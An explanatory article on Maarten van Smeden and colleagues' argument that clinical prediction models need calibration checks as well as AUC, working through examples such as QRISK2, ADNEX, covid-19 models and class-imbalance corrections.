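# Maarten van Smeden and the case for checking calibration in clinical prediction models

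## The 2019 paper and why a high AUC can hide wrong risks

Maarten van Smeden is a medical statistician at UMC Utrecht, a university hospital in the Netherlands. He studies how researchers build and test clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a condition, called the event. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to treat and to tell patients what to expect. In 2019 van Smeden and four colleagues published a paper pointing out that studies usually report whether a model ranks patients correctly by risk, but much less often whether the estimated risks are accurate.

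Maarten van Smeden is associate professor of epidemiologic methods and heads the methodology research program at the Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care, according to his UMC Utrecht staff profile. He and Olaf Cremer, a professor of intensive care, also direct UMC Utrecht's AI Methods Lab, which researches methods for medical AI and advises its developers and users.

Van Smeden has been blunt in public about the quality of published models. In a March Bluesky post, Van Smeden (2025) looked back at a review of covid-19 prediction models that he and the epidemiologist Laure Wynants had started five years earlier. Within a year they had reviewed more than 700 models, found many of them poor and decided to stop. He wrote that many external validation studies, which test a finished model on patients from another place, time or setting, later confirmed that many of the models were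 poor. He also has little patience for the idea that machine learning and statistics are separate worlds, since both use methods such as logistic regression. Likewise, according to the 2019 paper, a simple regression formula and a neural network can both produce wrong risks.

### An opinion article without new data

BMC Medicine published *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) as an opinion article on 16 December 2019. The authors collected no data of their own. They wrote for STRATOS, an international initiative that gives researchers guidance on designing and analyzing observational studies. Ben Van Calster of KU Leuven in Belgium drafted the text. He conceived the paper with David McLernon, van Smeden (then at Leiden University Medical Center), Wynants and Ewout Steyerberg, and all five reviewed and edited the draft.

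The full title calls calibration "the Achilles heel of predictive analytics", a label the authors credit to Shah, Steyerberg and Kent (2018). *Big Data and Predictive Analytics*, their two-page viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, covers four barriers to useful risk prediction that machine learning may not easily overcome. Steyerberg worked on both papers.

Van Calster and colleagues claim that a model can rank patients well by risk but still give unreliable risk estimates, and that patients can come to harm when they or their doctors act on those estimates.

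### Ten patients

Suppose a model gives ten patients risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 18%, 30%, 45% and 65%. Only the patients at 30% and 65% turn out to have the event.

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risks to patients with the event than to patients without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the AUROC or c-statistic), which is the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher risk than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Here, two patients with the event and eight without it make 16 pairs. The patient at 65% ranks above all eight, and the patient at 30% ranks above seven but below the one at 45%. The model therefore ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUC of about 0.94.

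Calibration is agreement between the predicted risks and the proportion of patients who have the event. The ten risks average 20%, and two of the ten patients have the event, so the model is right on average. Being right on average is the loosest of four levels of calibration, and ten patients are far too few to check the stricter ones.

Dividing every risk by 100 gives the patient at the top a predicted risk of 0.65% and the patient at the bottom 0.02%. The order of the patients stays the same, so all 16 comparisons come out as before and the AUC is still 0.94. Yet the model now predicts the event in one patient out of 500, when it happens in one out of five. The AUC cannot detect this error because it depends only on the order of the risks. Adding 15 percentage points to every risk would also leave it unchanged.

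In a Bluesky reply in December 2024, van Smeden described the AUC as "just" semi-proper. Roughly, a measure is proper if no set of predictions can score better on average than the true risks. The AUC meets this condition, but wrong risks in the right order score as well as the true ones. He added that researchers should use proper measures when they compare models.

### What a threshold does with a wrong risk

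Wrong risks matter when people act on them, often by using a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which doctors offer a patient an intervention. With a threshold of 20%, the original model flags three of the ten patients, including both who have the event. It flags nobody after its predicted risks are divided by 100, and if 15 percentage points are added instead, it flags eight patients, six of them without the event.

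Net benefit puts these results on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the event, FP (false positives) is the number who do not, n is the total number of patients, and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the last term is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so four false positives cancel out one true positive.

That exchange rate follows from the choice of threshold. Of five patients whose true risk is 20%, on average one will have the event and four will not. A doctor who is only just willing to treat at that risk therefore accepts four unnecessary treatments for each useful one. If the treatment had worse side effects, the doctor would choose a higher threshold, and each false positive would carry more weight in the formula.

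| Version of the model | Average risk | AUC | Flagged at 20% | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.94 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.175 |
| Every risk divided by 100 | 0.2% | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 points added to every risk | 35% | 0.94 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.05 |

Doctors would get a net benefit of 0 if they ignored the model and treated nobody. So the same ranking of patients, with the same AUC, can be useful or worthless depending on the predicted risks.

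A model that ranks patients less well can still have a higher net benefit. Suppose a competing model assigns the original ten risks but gives the 65% to a patient without the event, and the 45% and 30% to the two patients with it. Its AUC falls to 14/16, or 0.88. It still flags three people and catches both events, so its net benefit is 0.175, compared with 0.05 for the inflated model, which has the higher AUC. Van Calster and colleagues say that poor calibration may also make a real algorithm less useful than a well-calibrated competitor with a lower AUC.

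### False hope in IVF

The first of the paper's two cases, which involves no threshold, concerns models that predict the chance that in vitro fertilization (IVF) will lead to a live birth. Clinics can use these models to counsel couples before treatment. If a model strongly overestimates the chance, Van Calster and colleagues write, it gives false hope to people who are already going through a stressful experience. Couples may also make personal decisions in anticipation of a birth that is less likely than the model suggested.

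Discrimination is of little help to a couple who want to know their own chance, because it only measures how well a model ranks couples relative to each other. A model can have an excellent AUC and still fail them by estimating a 60% chance when the true chance is 30%.

The paper also says that treating a couple with a favorable prognosis unnecessarily exposes the woman to side effects such as ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, an overreaction of the ovaries to fertility drugs. This presumably refers to couples who would have conceived without IVF. If so, the relevant prediction is the chance of a birth without treatment, which is different from the prediction in the example. The argument about how a wrong prediction would affect people is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how far any particular IVF model overestimated or what couples did as a result.

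### QRISK2 against NICE Framingham

QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Researchers built QRISK2 from the records of UK patients. NICE Framingham is an American equation adjusted by NICE, the institute that issues clinical guidelines in England. Collins and Altman (2012) tested both in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, using the records of about 2 million patients from 364 general practices. These patients had 93,564 cardiovascular events.

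QRISK2 was well calibrated, except among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risks. NICE Framingham overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at nearly every age. In women, its predictions did not match how risk rises with age.

Van Calster and colleagues use this study to show that a model with a higher AUC can do worse in practice. They report an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

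The 2019 paper mistakenly compares QRISK2's AUC for men (0.771) with NICE Framingham's AUC for women (0.776). Collins and Altman reported the sexes separately, and QRISK2 ranked patients better in both. Its AUC was 0.771 against 0.750 among men, and 0.802 against 0.776 among women. These models are therefore not an example of a model with a lower AUC being more useful, though the ten invented patients show that this is possible.

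The numbers of men selected are correct, and they still make the point about calibration:

| Model and threshold | Men flagged per 1,000 | Flagged men with a recorded event | Events among men not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2-2011 at 20% | 110 | 18 | 36 |
| NICE Framingham at 20% | 206 | 27 | 27 |
| QRISK2-2011 at 15% | 191 | 27 | 27 |

Lowering the QRISK2 threshold by 5 points closes most of the gap, so most of the difference between 110 and 206 comes from the inflated risks, and only a little from the poorer ranking. A doctor who used NICE Framingham with a 20% threshold was in effect treating men whose true risk was as low as about 15%. At that risk, 85 men have no event for every 15 who do, so there are nearly six unnecessary treatments for each useful one, when the doctor had meant to accept at most four.

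NICE Framingham also identified more of the men who fell ill, 27 per 1,000 against 18 for QRISK2. Whether that makes up for the extra treatment depends on how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. Per 1,000 men, NICE Framingham flagged 96 more than QRISK2 did, of whom nine had a recorded event and 87 did not. If four false positives are acceptable for each true positive, nine true positives justify 36 false positives, well below the actual 87.

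This sum makes NICE Framingham look worse than it is, because half of the patients had less than 5.75 years of follow-up and some of the 87 would have had an event within ten years. Collins and Altman calculated net benefit with a method that allows for records that end early. They still found a higher net benefit for QRISK2 at the 20% threshold, equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no increase in unnecessary treatment. That figure combines gains and losses, and QRISK2 actually flagged fewer of the men who had events. Another weakness was that the cholesterol ratio, which both models need, was missing for almost 78% of patients, so the researchers had to fill it in statistically.

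### From different treatment to harm

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from the cardiovascular case that overestimating risk leads to overtreatment, and add that underestimating it leads to undertreatment. Both inferences are reasonable if doctors follow the threshold, but the paper gives no example of the second.

Collins and Altman applied the two models retrospectively to records from 1994 to 2008 and counted which patients each model would have placed above or below a threshold. They did not compare patients whose doctors had used different models, or count side effects or heart attacks prevented, so neither half of their result shows that patients were harmed. It is also unclear how many doctors still relied on NICE Framingham after NICE withdrew its recommendation in February 2010 and left them free to choose a model. NICE's updated 2023 guideline recommends a newer version of QRISK,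 QRISK3, according to a later cohort study, *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*.

The harm to the 96 extra men per 1,000 depends on what doctors would have offered them and how many would have accepted. A cheap drug with mild side effects might have wasted some money and caused some needless worry, and a few of the men would have gained from it. The same error in the risks would be far more serious if the treatment were surgery. The harm also depends on the 20% threshold, which Collins and Altman thought might need revisiting, probably with different values for women and men. A lower threshold would make some of the "unnecessary" treatment worthwhile.

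## How calibration is measured, lost and corrected

### Four levels

In 2016 Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues described four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. Van Smeden did not co-write it, but he and his colleagues used the same levels in the 2019 paper.

| Level | What has to match | How researchers check it |
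|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk and the overall proportion of patients with the event | Observed-to-expected ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The average, and also how widely the risks are spread | Calibration intercept and calibration slope |
| Moderate | Each predicted risk and the proportion of events among patients given that risk | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The predicted risk and the proportion of events for every combination of patient characteristics | Rarely possible in practice |

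The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of patients who had the event divided by the sum of all the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the predicted risks are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high. A model that gives every patient a risk equal to the overall proportion of events has a ratio of 1, but it would be no help in deciding whom to treat.

The calibration intercept and slope use log odds. The log odds of a risk p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a risk of 50%, negative for lower risks and positive for higher ones. Let L be the log odds of a patient's predicted risk. To find the calibration intercept, researchers fit this equation to the outcomes of the validation patients:

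log odds of the event = α + L

The only unknown is α, the calibration intercept. Adding α to every patient's L makes the predictions right on average, so α is negative if the predicted risks are too high and positive if they are too low.

To find the calibration slope, they let the multiplier of L vary as well:

log odds of the event = a + b × L

Here b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If b = 0.5 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average. The a in this equation is not the calibration intercept, because its value depends on the slope.

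A model with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 is calibrated only in the weak sense, because these two numbers do not measure every kind of error. An ordinary logistic regression always reaches this level on the data used to build it. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues built a model that left out a strong interaction, in which the effect of one predictor depended on another. The intercept and slope were perfect on the 10,000 simulated patients used to build the model, but the calibration curve was visibly wrong.

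Moderate calibration is what most people mean by the word: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten have the event. The 2016 authors recommend aiming for this level. They proved that using a moderately calibrated model can't give a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. To see why, take a group of patients with predicted risk p and a decision threshold t. A proportion p of them really do have the event, so treating the group adds this much net benefit per patient:

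p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive when p is above the threshold and negative below it. Doctors who follow the threshold therefore treat only the groups in which treatment does more good than harm, given how they have chosen to weigh the two. Weak calibration does not guarantee this.

Strong calibration would be better still, because patients who share a predicted risk of 10% may include some whose risk is 5% and others whose risk is 15%. But it is nearly impossible to check. The 2016 simulations used four predictors with three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. In a sample of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed proportion of events could only be 0% or 100%. Even 10,000 patients were too few for a clear result, and a continuous predictor such as age makes the check impossible. The 2016 paper calls strong calibration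 utopian and warns that pursuing it encourages overly complex models.

### Drawing the curve

A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion of events on the vertical axis. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Since each patient either has the event or doesn't, researchers must estimate the proportion from patients with similar predictions.

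One way to check calibration is to split the patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point per group. But patients with quite different risks can land in the same group, and the plot changes if the group boundaries move. Smoothing methods such as loess, a common choice, avoid these boundaries. Loess fits a small regression at each point along the range of predicted risks, giving most weight to the patients whose predictions are closest. The fitted values form a curve, and a 95% confidence band shows how uncertain it is.

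The band matters because curves from small samples are unreliable. Van Calster and colleagues simulated validations of a model they knew to be correct, with between 100 and 1,000 patients and an event rate of 50%. The curves still often strayed from the diagonal, and they varied more than the slope did. Van Calster and colleagues suggested at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it for the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a curve. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) had given similar advice in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They tested six published models on repeated samples from a large real data set and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

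Later work shows that these numbers can be too low. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, researchers simulated validations of a well-calibrated model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, roughly 0.77 to 1.23. With 200 events, it was still 0.33 wide. The interval for the AUC was only 0.09 wide with 100 events, so a study large enough to measure discrimination can be too small to measure calibration.

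The newer advice is to calculate the sample size for each model and population. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give formulas for the AUC, the calibration slope and mean calibration. Many published validations are still too small, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, a guide in the BMJ. It illustrates the problem with 100 random samples of 100 patients from a hypothetical population in which a covid-19 model was well calibrated. The calibration curves varied widely between samples.

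In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues accepted that researchers with few patients could report only the intercept and slope. This is a reasonable fallback, but the thrombosis simulations suggest that they may not learn much from the slope either.

### Against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Many researchers have used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead. It sorts patients into risk groups, compares the predicted and observed numbers of events in each, and produces a P value. The 2016 paper still listed it among the ways to check moderate calibration, while noting that it had performed poorly in simulations. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues recommended against it, arguing that the groups are artificial, that the test often misses miscalibration, and that a P value doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low, or by how much. The test can therefore miss badly wrong risks in a small study, while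 in a very large one a trivial error gives a significant result.

### ADNEX: good ranking, low risks

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guide that van Smeden co-wrote, uses ADNEX as a worked example. The authors tested the model on 894 women from a later period, 2015 to 2019. The tumor turned out to be malignant in 434 of them.

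The AUC was 0.91, but the predicted risks added up to only about 353 malignant tumors, while 434 were observed, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23. The smoothed calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the predicted risks were too low across nearly the whole range.

| Measure | Perfect value | Original ADNEX | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
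| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average gap between predicted risk and smoothed curve | 0 | 9.4 points | 1.4 points |

Adding 0.81 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^0.81, or about 2.25. A stated risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.25, a risk of 20%. The same correction raises a stated risk of 50% to 69%. The error at 10% matters because guidelines often recommend that risk as the threshold for more extensive surgery.

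The slope of 0.93 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of the risks was about right. (One of the guide's supplementary tables reverses the meaning of a high and a low slope, but the main text has it right.)

For the last column, Van Calster and colleagues adjusted both the intercept and the slope. The values there are perfect because they tested the correction on the same 894 women they used to fit it. They would need new patients to test whether the correction lasts. The AUC stayed the same, and net benefit at the 10% threshold barely changed.

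### Why predictions go wrong

Van Calster and colleagues divide the causes of poor calibration into those that come from the patients and setting and those that come from the model and its data.

Hospitals differ in how common a disease is among their patients, and a model's predictors account for some of this difference but usually not all of it. A model built at a university hospital, where the disease may be more common, may therefore overestimate risk at a regional hospital. Patients and care also change over time. European clinics now transfer fewer embryos per IVF cycle and freeze more for later use, so an older model may misjudge the chance of a birth today.

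Overfitting happens when a model is too complex for the amount of data and learns random noise. Common causes are too many candidate predictors, choosing predictors by statistical significance, and using a very flexible algorithm on a small sample. The predicted risks are then too extreme. Even a correctly specified model can overfit. In one of the 2016 simulations, such a model with four predictors, fitted to 100 patients (56 of whom had the event) and tested on 10,000 others, had a calibration slope of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.67, against 0.72 for the true model. When the model was fitted to 10,000 patients, the slope was 1.00.

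Measurement can also differ between settings. If one laboratory's test kit gives higher readings than another's, the same patient gets a different predicted risk in each place. Researchers can cause miscalibration themselves by rebalancing their data so that a rare event looks common.

### Diagnosis and prognosis

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam argues that a change in the mix of patients may affect diagnostic and prognostic models in opposite ways. Van Amsterdam, like van Smeden, works at the Julius Center in Utrecht.

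In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, as pneumonia causes a fever. Suppose pneumonia is more common in a hospital than in a general practice but produces the same symptoms in both. A model developed in the practice will have the same AUC in the hospital, because the AUC depends only on how the findings differ between people with and without the disease. But its predicted risks will be too low, because the same fever points to pneumonia more often in the hospital. If 20% of patients have pneumonia in the practice and 50% in the hospital, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so every patient's predicted odds should be four times as high. Findings that correctly indicate a 20% risk in the practice indicate a 50% risk in the hospital.

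This is a constant shift in the log odds, so changing the intercept would correct it completely. ADNEX shows this pattern, with a high AUC, a slope near 1 and an intercept well above 0, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

In prognosis, the predictors usually come before the outcome and help to cause it, as age and diabetes do for heart disease. A diabetes clinic has more high-risk patients than a general practice, but patients with the same characteristics may have the same risk in either place. If they do, a model that is calibrated in one will also be calibrated in the other. Its AUC can still rise or fall, because patients are harder to rank when their risks are similar.

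These results depend on strong conditions. Causes must produce effects in the same way in both settings, and many diagnostic models don't fit the pattern because they include risk factors such as age. Van Amsterdam's proof for prognosis also assumes strong calibration, which means that the predicted risk is correct for every combination of predictor values. The 2016 paper describes this as out of reach.

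The evidence from real models covers only half of the theory. Van Amsterdam compared the AUC in 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models with the AUC in the original studies. The relative change varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data set had no calibration figures with which to test the theory's predictions about calibration. The practical advice is sensible but still tentative. A diagnostic model will probably need recalibrating in a new setting, and a drop in AUC alone is not enough reason to refit a prognostic model.

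### From a new intercept to a new model

Researchers can best prevent overfitting during development, by planning the analysis in advance and keeping the model simple enough for the data. Penalized regression, which pulls the predictors' weights toward zero, can help, but Van Calster and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a solution in small data sets. They write that it is sometimes reasonable not to develop a model at all.

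If an existing model is miscalibrated, the simplest correction is to change its intercept. This means estimating one number, so it needs the least data, but it corrects only mean calibration. Logistic recalibration estimates a new intercept and a slope together and corrects weak calibration. It resembles Platt scaling, a standard method in machine learning. Neither correction changes how patients are ranked by predicted risk, provided the slope is positive, so neither can improve the AUC.

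Refitting re-estimates the weight of every predictor. According to the 2016 paper, it should lead to moderate calibration, though researchers may also have to reconsider the shape of some effects. It needs the most data, because a refit on a small sample can overfit just as the original model did. The 2019 paper specifies a "relatively large" sample but gives no number. Some teams now update their models continuously as their patients change.

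### The coronary model in Innsbruck

The 2019 paper illustrates refitting with a model that estimates the probability of obstructive coronary artery disease, a serious narrowing of the heart's arteries, in people with chest pain. Researchers developed the model with data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centers, of whom 31% had the disease. Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues (2017), in *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model*, tested the model on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, of whom 44% had the disease.

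The AUC was 0.69, down from 0.79 in the original study. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were much too high on average, and the slope was 0.63, so they were also too extreme. The intercept and slope come from separate fits. The intercept applies only when the slope is fixed at 1, so putting both into one equation would give the wrong correction.

A model developed in a population with less disease should underestimate risk where disease is more common. The 2019 paper doesn't explain the overestimation, but Edlinger and colleagues offer two clues.

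One is that 31% was the wrong figure for comparison. The 18 centers had very different kinds of patients, and in the high-prevalence hospitals about 60% had the disease. Edlinger and colleagues compared Innsbruck with those hospitals and attributed the negative intercept to a lower prevalence than expected. Prevalence varies greatly with how patients are referred. In a European pilot study, *Clinical pre-test probability for obstructive coronary artery disease*, 45% of patients sent for invasive angiography had the disease, compared with 19% of those sent for a CT scan. The coronary model also used the setting as a predictor, according to Radcliffe Cardiology's *Novel CAD Risk Prediction Tool More Accurate than Existing Models*. If the Innsbruck team entered their clinic as a high-prevalence setting, that would have raised the predicted risks, but they don't report how they coded it.

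The other clue is chest pain. The developers counted it as typical only if it met set criteria, such as starting with exertion and easing with rest. Doctors in Innsbruck recorded it more loosely, as part of routine care. Typical chest pain multiplied the odds of disease by 7.4 in the original study, but chest pain as recorded in Innsbruck multiplied them by only 1.7. The model therefore greatly raised many patients' predicted risk for a symptom that was much more weakly associated with disease in Innsbruck.

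A new intercept and slope would not have fully corrected this, because the slope shrinks every predictor's weight by the same factor, and chest pain needed a larger reduction than most. Edlinger and colleagues had 2,127 patients with the disease and 2,761 without it, enough to re-estimate all the weights. Refitting brought the calibration curve much closer to the diagonal, although they checked this on the same patients they used to refit the model. The AUC rose only to 0.70. The new weights also depend on how Innsbruck's doctors recorded chest pain. If the doctors started using the stricter criteria, the refitted model would probably give too little weight to typical chest pain and need correcting again.

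## How medical AI research has responded

Reviews of medical AI now often repeat the 2019 paper's argument, but many of the studies they cover still don't report calibration.

In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) asked whether machine learning models are ready to replace the established risk scores in heart surgery. They repeated the "Achilles heel" label for calibration and warned that patients who would benefit from surgery can be denied it when a model ranks patients well but misestimates their risk. Of the six representative studies they tabulated, all reported an AUC, two reported calibration, and one tested its model at other hospitals. In the largest, with 227,087 UK patients, the AUC was about 0.83 for machine learning and 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, a standard score, and machine learning did not improve calibration.

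The findings are similar for appendicitis in children. Of the ten studies that Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) appraised in *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, three reported some measure of calibration and none reported net benefit. Calibration did not apply to one of the ten, which tested language models as an aid for guideline writers and did not predict risks.

Both teams chose their studies by hand, so these counts can't show how common the problem is. But Bašković and Pogorelić deliberately favored larger, more complete studies, so the rest of their field may well do worse.

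Cancer researchers use the argument too. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, a review from August 2026, cites the 2019 paper and applies its argument to decisions near a threshold, such as whether to avoid chest radiotherapy because of the risk of lung inflammation. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for oncologists from July 2026, advises against using a model with poor calibration and no net benefit, even if its AUC is high. But *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, lists eight earlier reviews in its field that never mention calibration.

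### Hundreds of covid-19 models

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a review that van Smeden and Wynants started, shows what researchers reported in the months after the 2019 paper. The team updated the review as more models appeared, with van Smeden as last author.

The first update covered 66 models from 51 studies. Only five of the studies assessed calibration, and two of those probably used a poor method. The reviewers rated every model at high risk of bias ("high or unclear" in the abstract), meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look better than it was. Under PROBAST, the checklist they used, a missing calibration check is a flaw, and for eight studies it was the only reason the analysis got the worst rating.

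One of the few models with a proper check predicted death in hospital. Among 130 patients at another Chinese center, it had an AUC of 0.98 and a calibration slope of 2.5, so its predicted risks were much too close to the average. If its predictions of 50% were accurate, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 3%.

The final update covered research published up to February 2021 and included 731 models or validations. By then tests for the virus were widely available, so Wynants and colleagues analyzed only the 606 that dealt with prognosis or with risk in the general population.

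| Final update | Number of the 606 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of bias | 545 | 90% |
| Unclear risk of bias | 32 | 5% |
| Low risk of bias | 29 | 5% |
| Sample too small | 408 | 67% |
| Calibration plot shown | 156 | 26% |
| Calibration plot from external data | 106 | 17% |

Many teams could not have measured calibration well even if they had tried, because they had too few events. The median external validation in covid-19 patients had 299 patients and 42 events, when the usual advice was at least 100 events. About a quarter of the models had a low risk of bias in everything except the analysis, so better statistics might have lowered their overall risk of bias.

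These numbers are weak evidence of the 2019 paper's influence, because the review stopped 14 months after the paper was published and the researchers were working in an emergency. The two updates don't show a trend either, because the first counted studies, mostly of diagnostic models, and the last counted prognostic models.

Van Smeden and others later tested some of the models on new patients. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) could test only four of the 144 models they started with. Most of the others needed blood tests, scans or other information that was missing from the data. They tested the four models on 11,338 hospital patients in nine low- and middle-income countries, and 1,063 of these patients died.

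| Model | Predicts | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Death | 0.84 | 4.36 | 0.79 |
| Berzuini | Death | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Wang | Death | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| Zhou | Intensive care | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The Zhang model had the highest AUC, though the confidence intervals for the top two AUCs overlapped, and more than four patients died for every death it predicted. The 2019 paper wrongly claimed to find the same combination of higher AUC and worse calibration when comparing QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. The Zhang model's developers had used 12 predictors and data from 769 patients, only 30 of whom died. Its calibration intercept was 1.95, so its predicted odds of death needed to be multiplied by about seven to be right on average. That correction would not have worked for every country, because the size of the error varied widely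 between them.

### Balancing the data

If only 1% of patients have an event, a model that classifies everyone as low-risk is right 99% of the time but misses every patient who has the event. Many developers attribute this to "class imbalance", the unequal numbers of patients with and without the event, and artificially balance the training data.

Researchers have three common ways to balance the sizes of two patient groups. Random undersampling discards patients from the larger group until the two are equal in size. Random oversampling copies patients from the smaller group. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients for the smaller group, each with values between those of two similar real patients.

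Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three corrections in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumor, which was malignant in 658 of them (20%). They built models on 2,695 women, 518 with a malignant tumor, and tested them on the other 674. The predictors were age, the tumor's largest diameter and the number of papillary structures, which are small growths in the tumor. They fitted ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression, a penalized version, to the original data and to each of the three balanced sets, making eight models.

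Balancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, and the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. It lowered the calibration intercept from 0.06 for ordinary regression and 0.05 for ridge regression to between −1.32 and −1.50, which means the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer.

The size of the error is easy to predict. In the original training data, 518 women had a malignant tumor and 2,177 did not, so the odds of malignancy were 0.24. Balancing the data multiplied the odds by 4.2, to 1, and the models learned the inflated odds. The natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44, so the intercept should be about −1.44, in the middle of the range the researchers found. A woman with an actual risk of 19% would get a predicted risk of 50%.

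The unbalanced models did about as well as the balanced ones once the researchers lowered the threshold from 50% to 19.2%, the proportion of women in the training data who had cancer. Developers like balancing because it seems to help a model find more cases, and at a threshold of 50% the balanced models detected 69% to 75% of the cancers, compared with only about 30% for the unbalanced models. But they correctly cleared only 74% to 78% of the women with benign tumors, compared with 96%. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the estimated risks, so doctors can still choose a different one. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to treat nobody than to use them.

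The team then simulated 24 scenarios, combining two sizes of training set (2,500 or 5,000 patients), four numbers of predictors (3, 6, 12 or 24) and three event rates. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 simulated patients. The median AUC without balancing was never lower than with it. The error in the risks grew as the event became rarer, much as the same arithmetic predicts:

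| Event rate | Intercept expected from the change in odds | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

In the simulations, the researchers tried to repair the balanced models by estimating a new intercept from the original, unbalanced data. This brought the median calibration intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling had left only about 25 patients with the event and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary regression failed. A new intercept also can't correct the spread of the predicted risks, which was often too wide after balancing, especially with SMOTE. Since balancing had not improved the AUC, even the successfully repaired models were no better than models fitted to the original data.

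Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression and called for studies of other algorithms. Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*. They trained eight algorithms, including random forests and a neural network, on 1,377 stroke patients at one hospital in Kashgar, China, and tested them on 1,015 patients at another. The models estimated the chance that a patient had taken more than 4.5 hours to reach the hospital. More than 80% of patients had, so they used SMOTE to add synthetic patients who arrived on time. The logistic model then predicted too few delays.

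The team compared the algorithms by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. All eight algorithms scored better without SMOTE when they used the 19 predictors chosen for the main analysis, but only five did when they used all 36 candidate predictors. For logistic regression with the 19 predictors, the score was 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model lowered its score to 0.123, which was no better than the score without SMOTE.

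This suggests that the problem extends beyond logistic regression, but the evidence comes from one data set, and the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Zeng and colleagues reported the intercept and slope only for logistic regression. Their models were meant for reviewing hospital services, so no patient's treatment depended on them.

### The AUC of a perfect model

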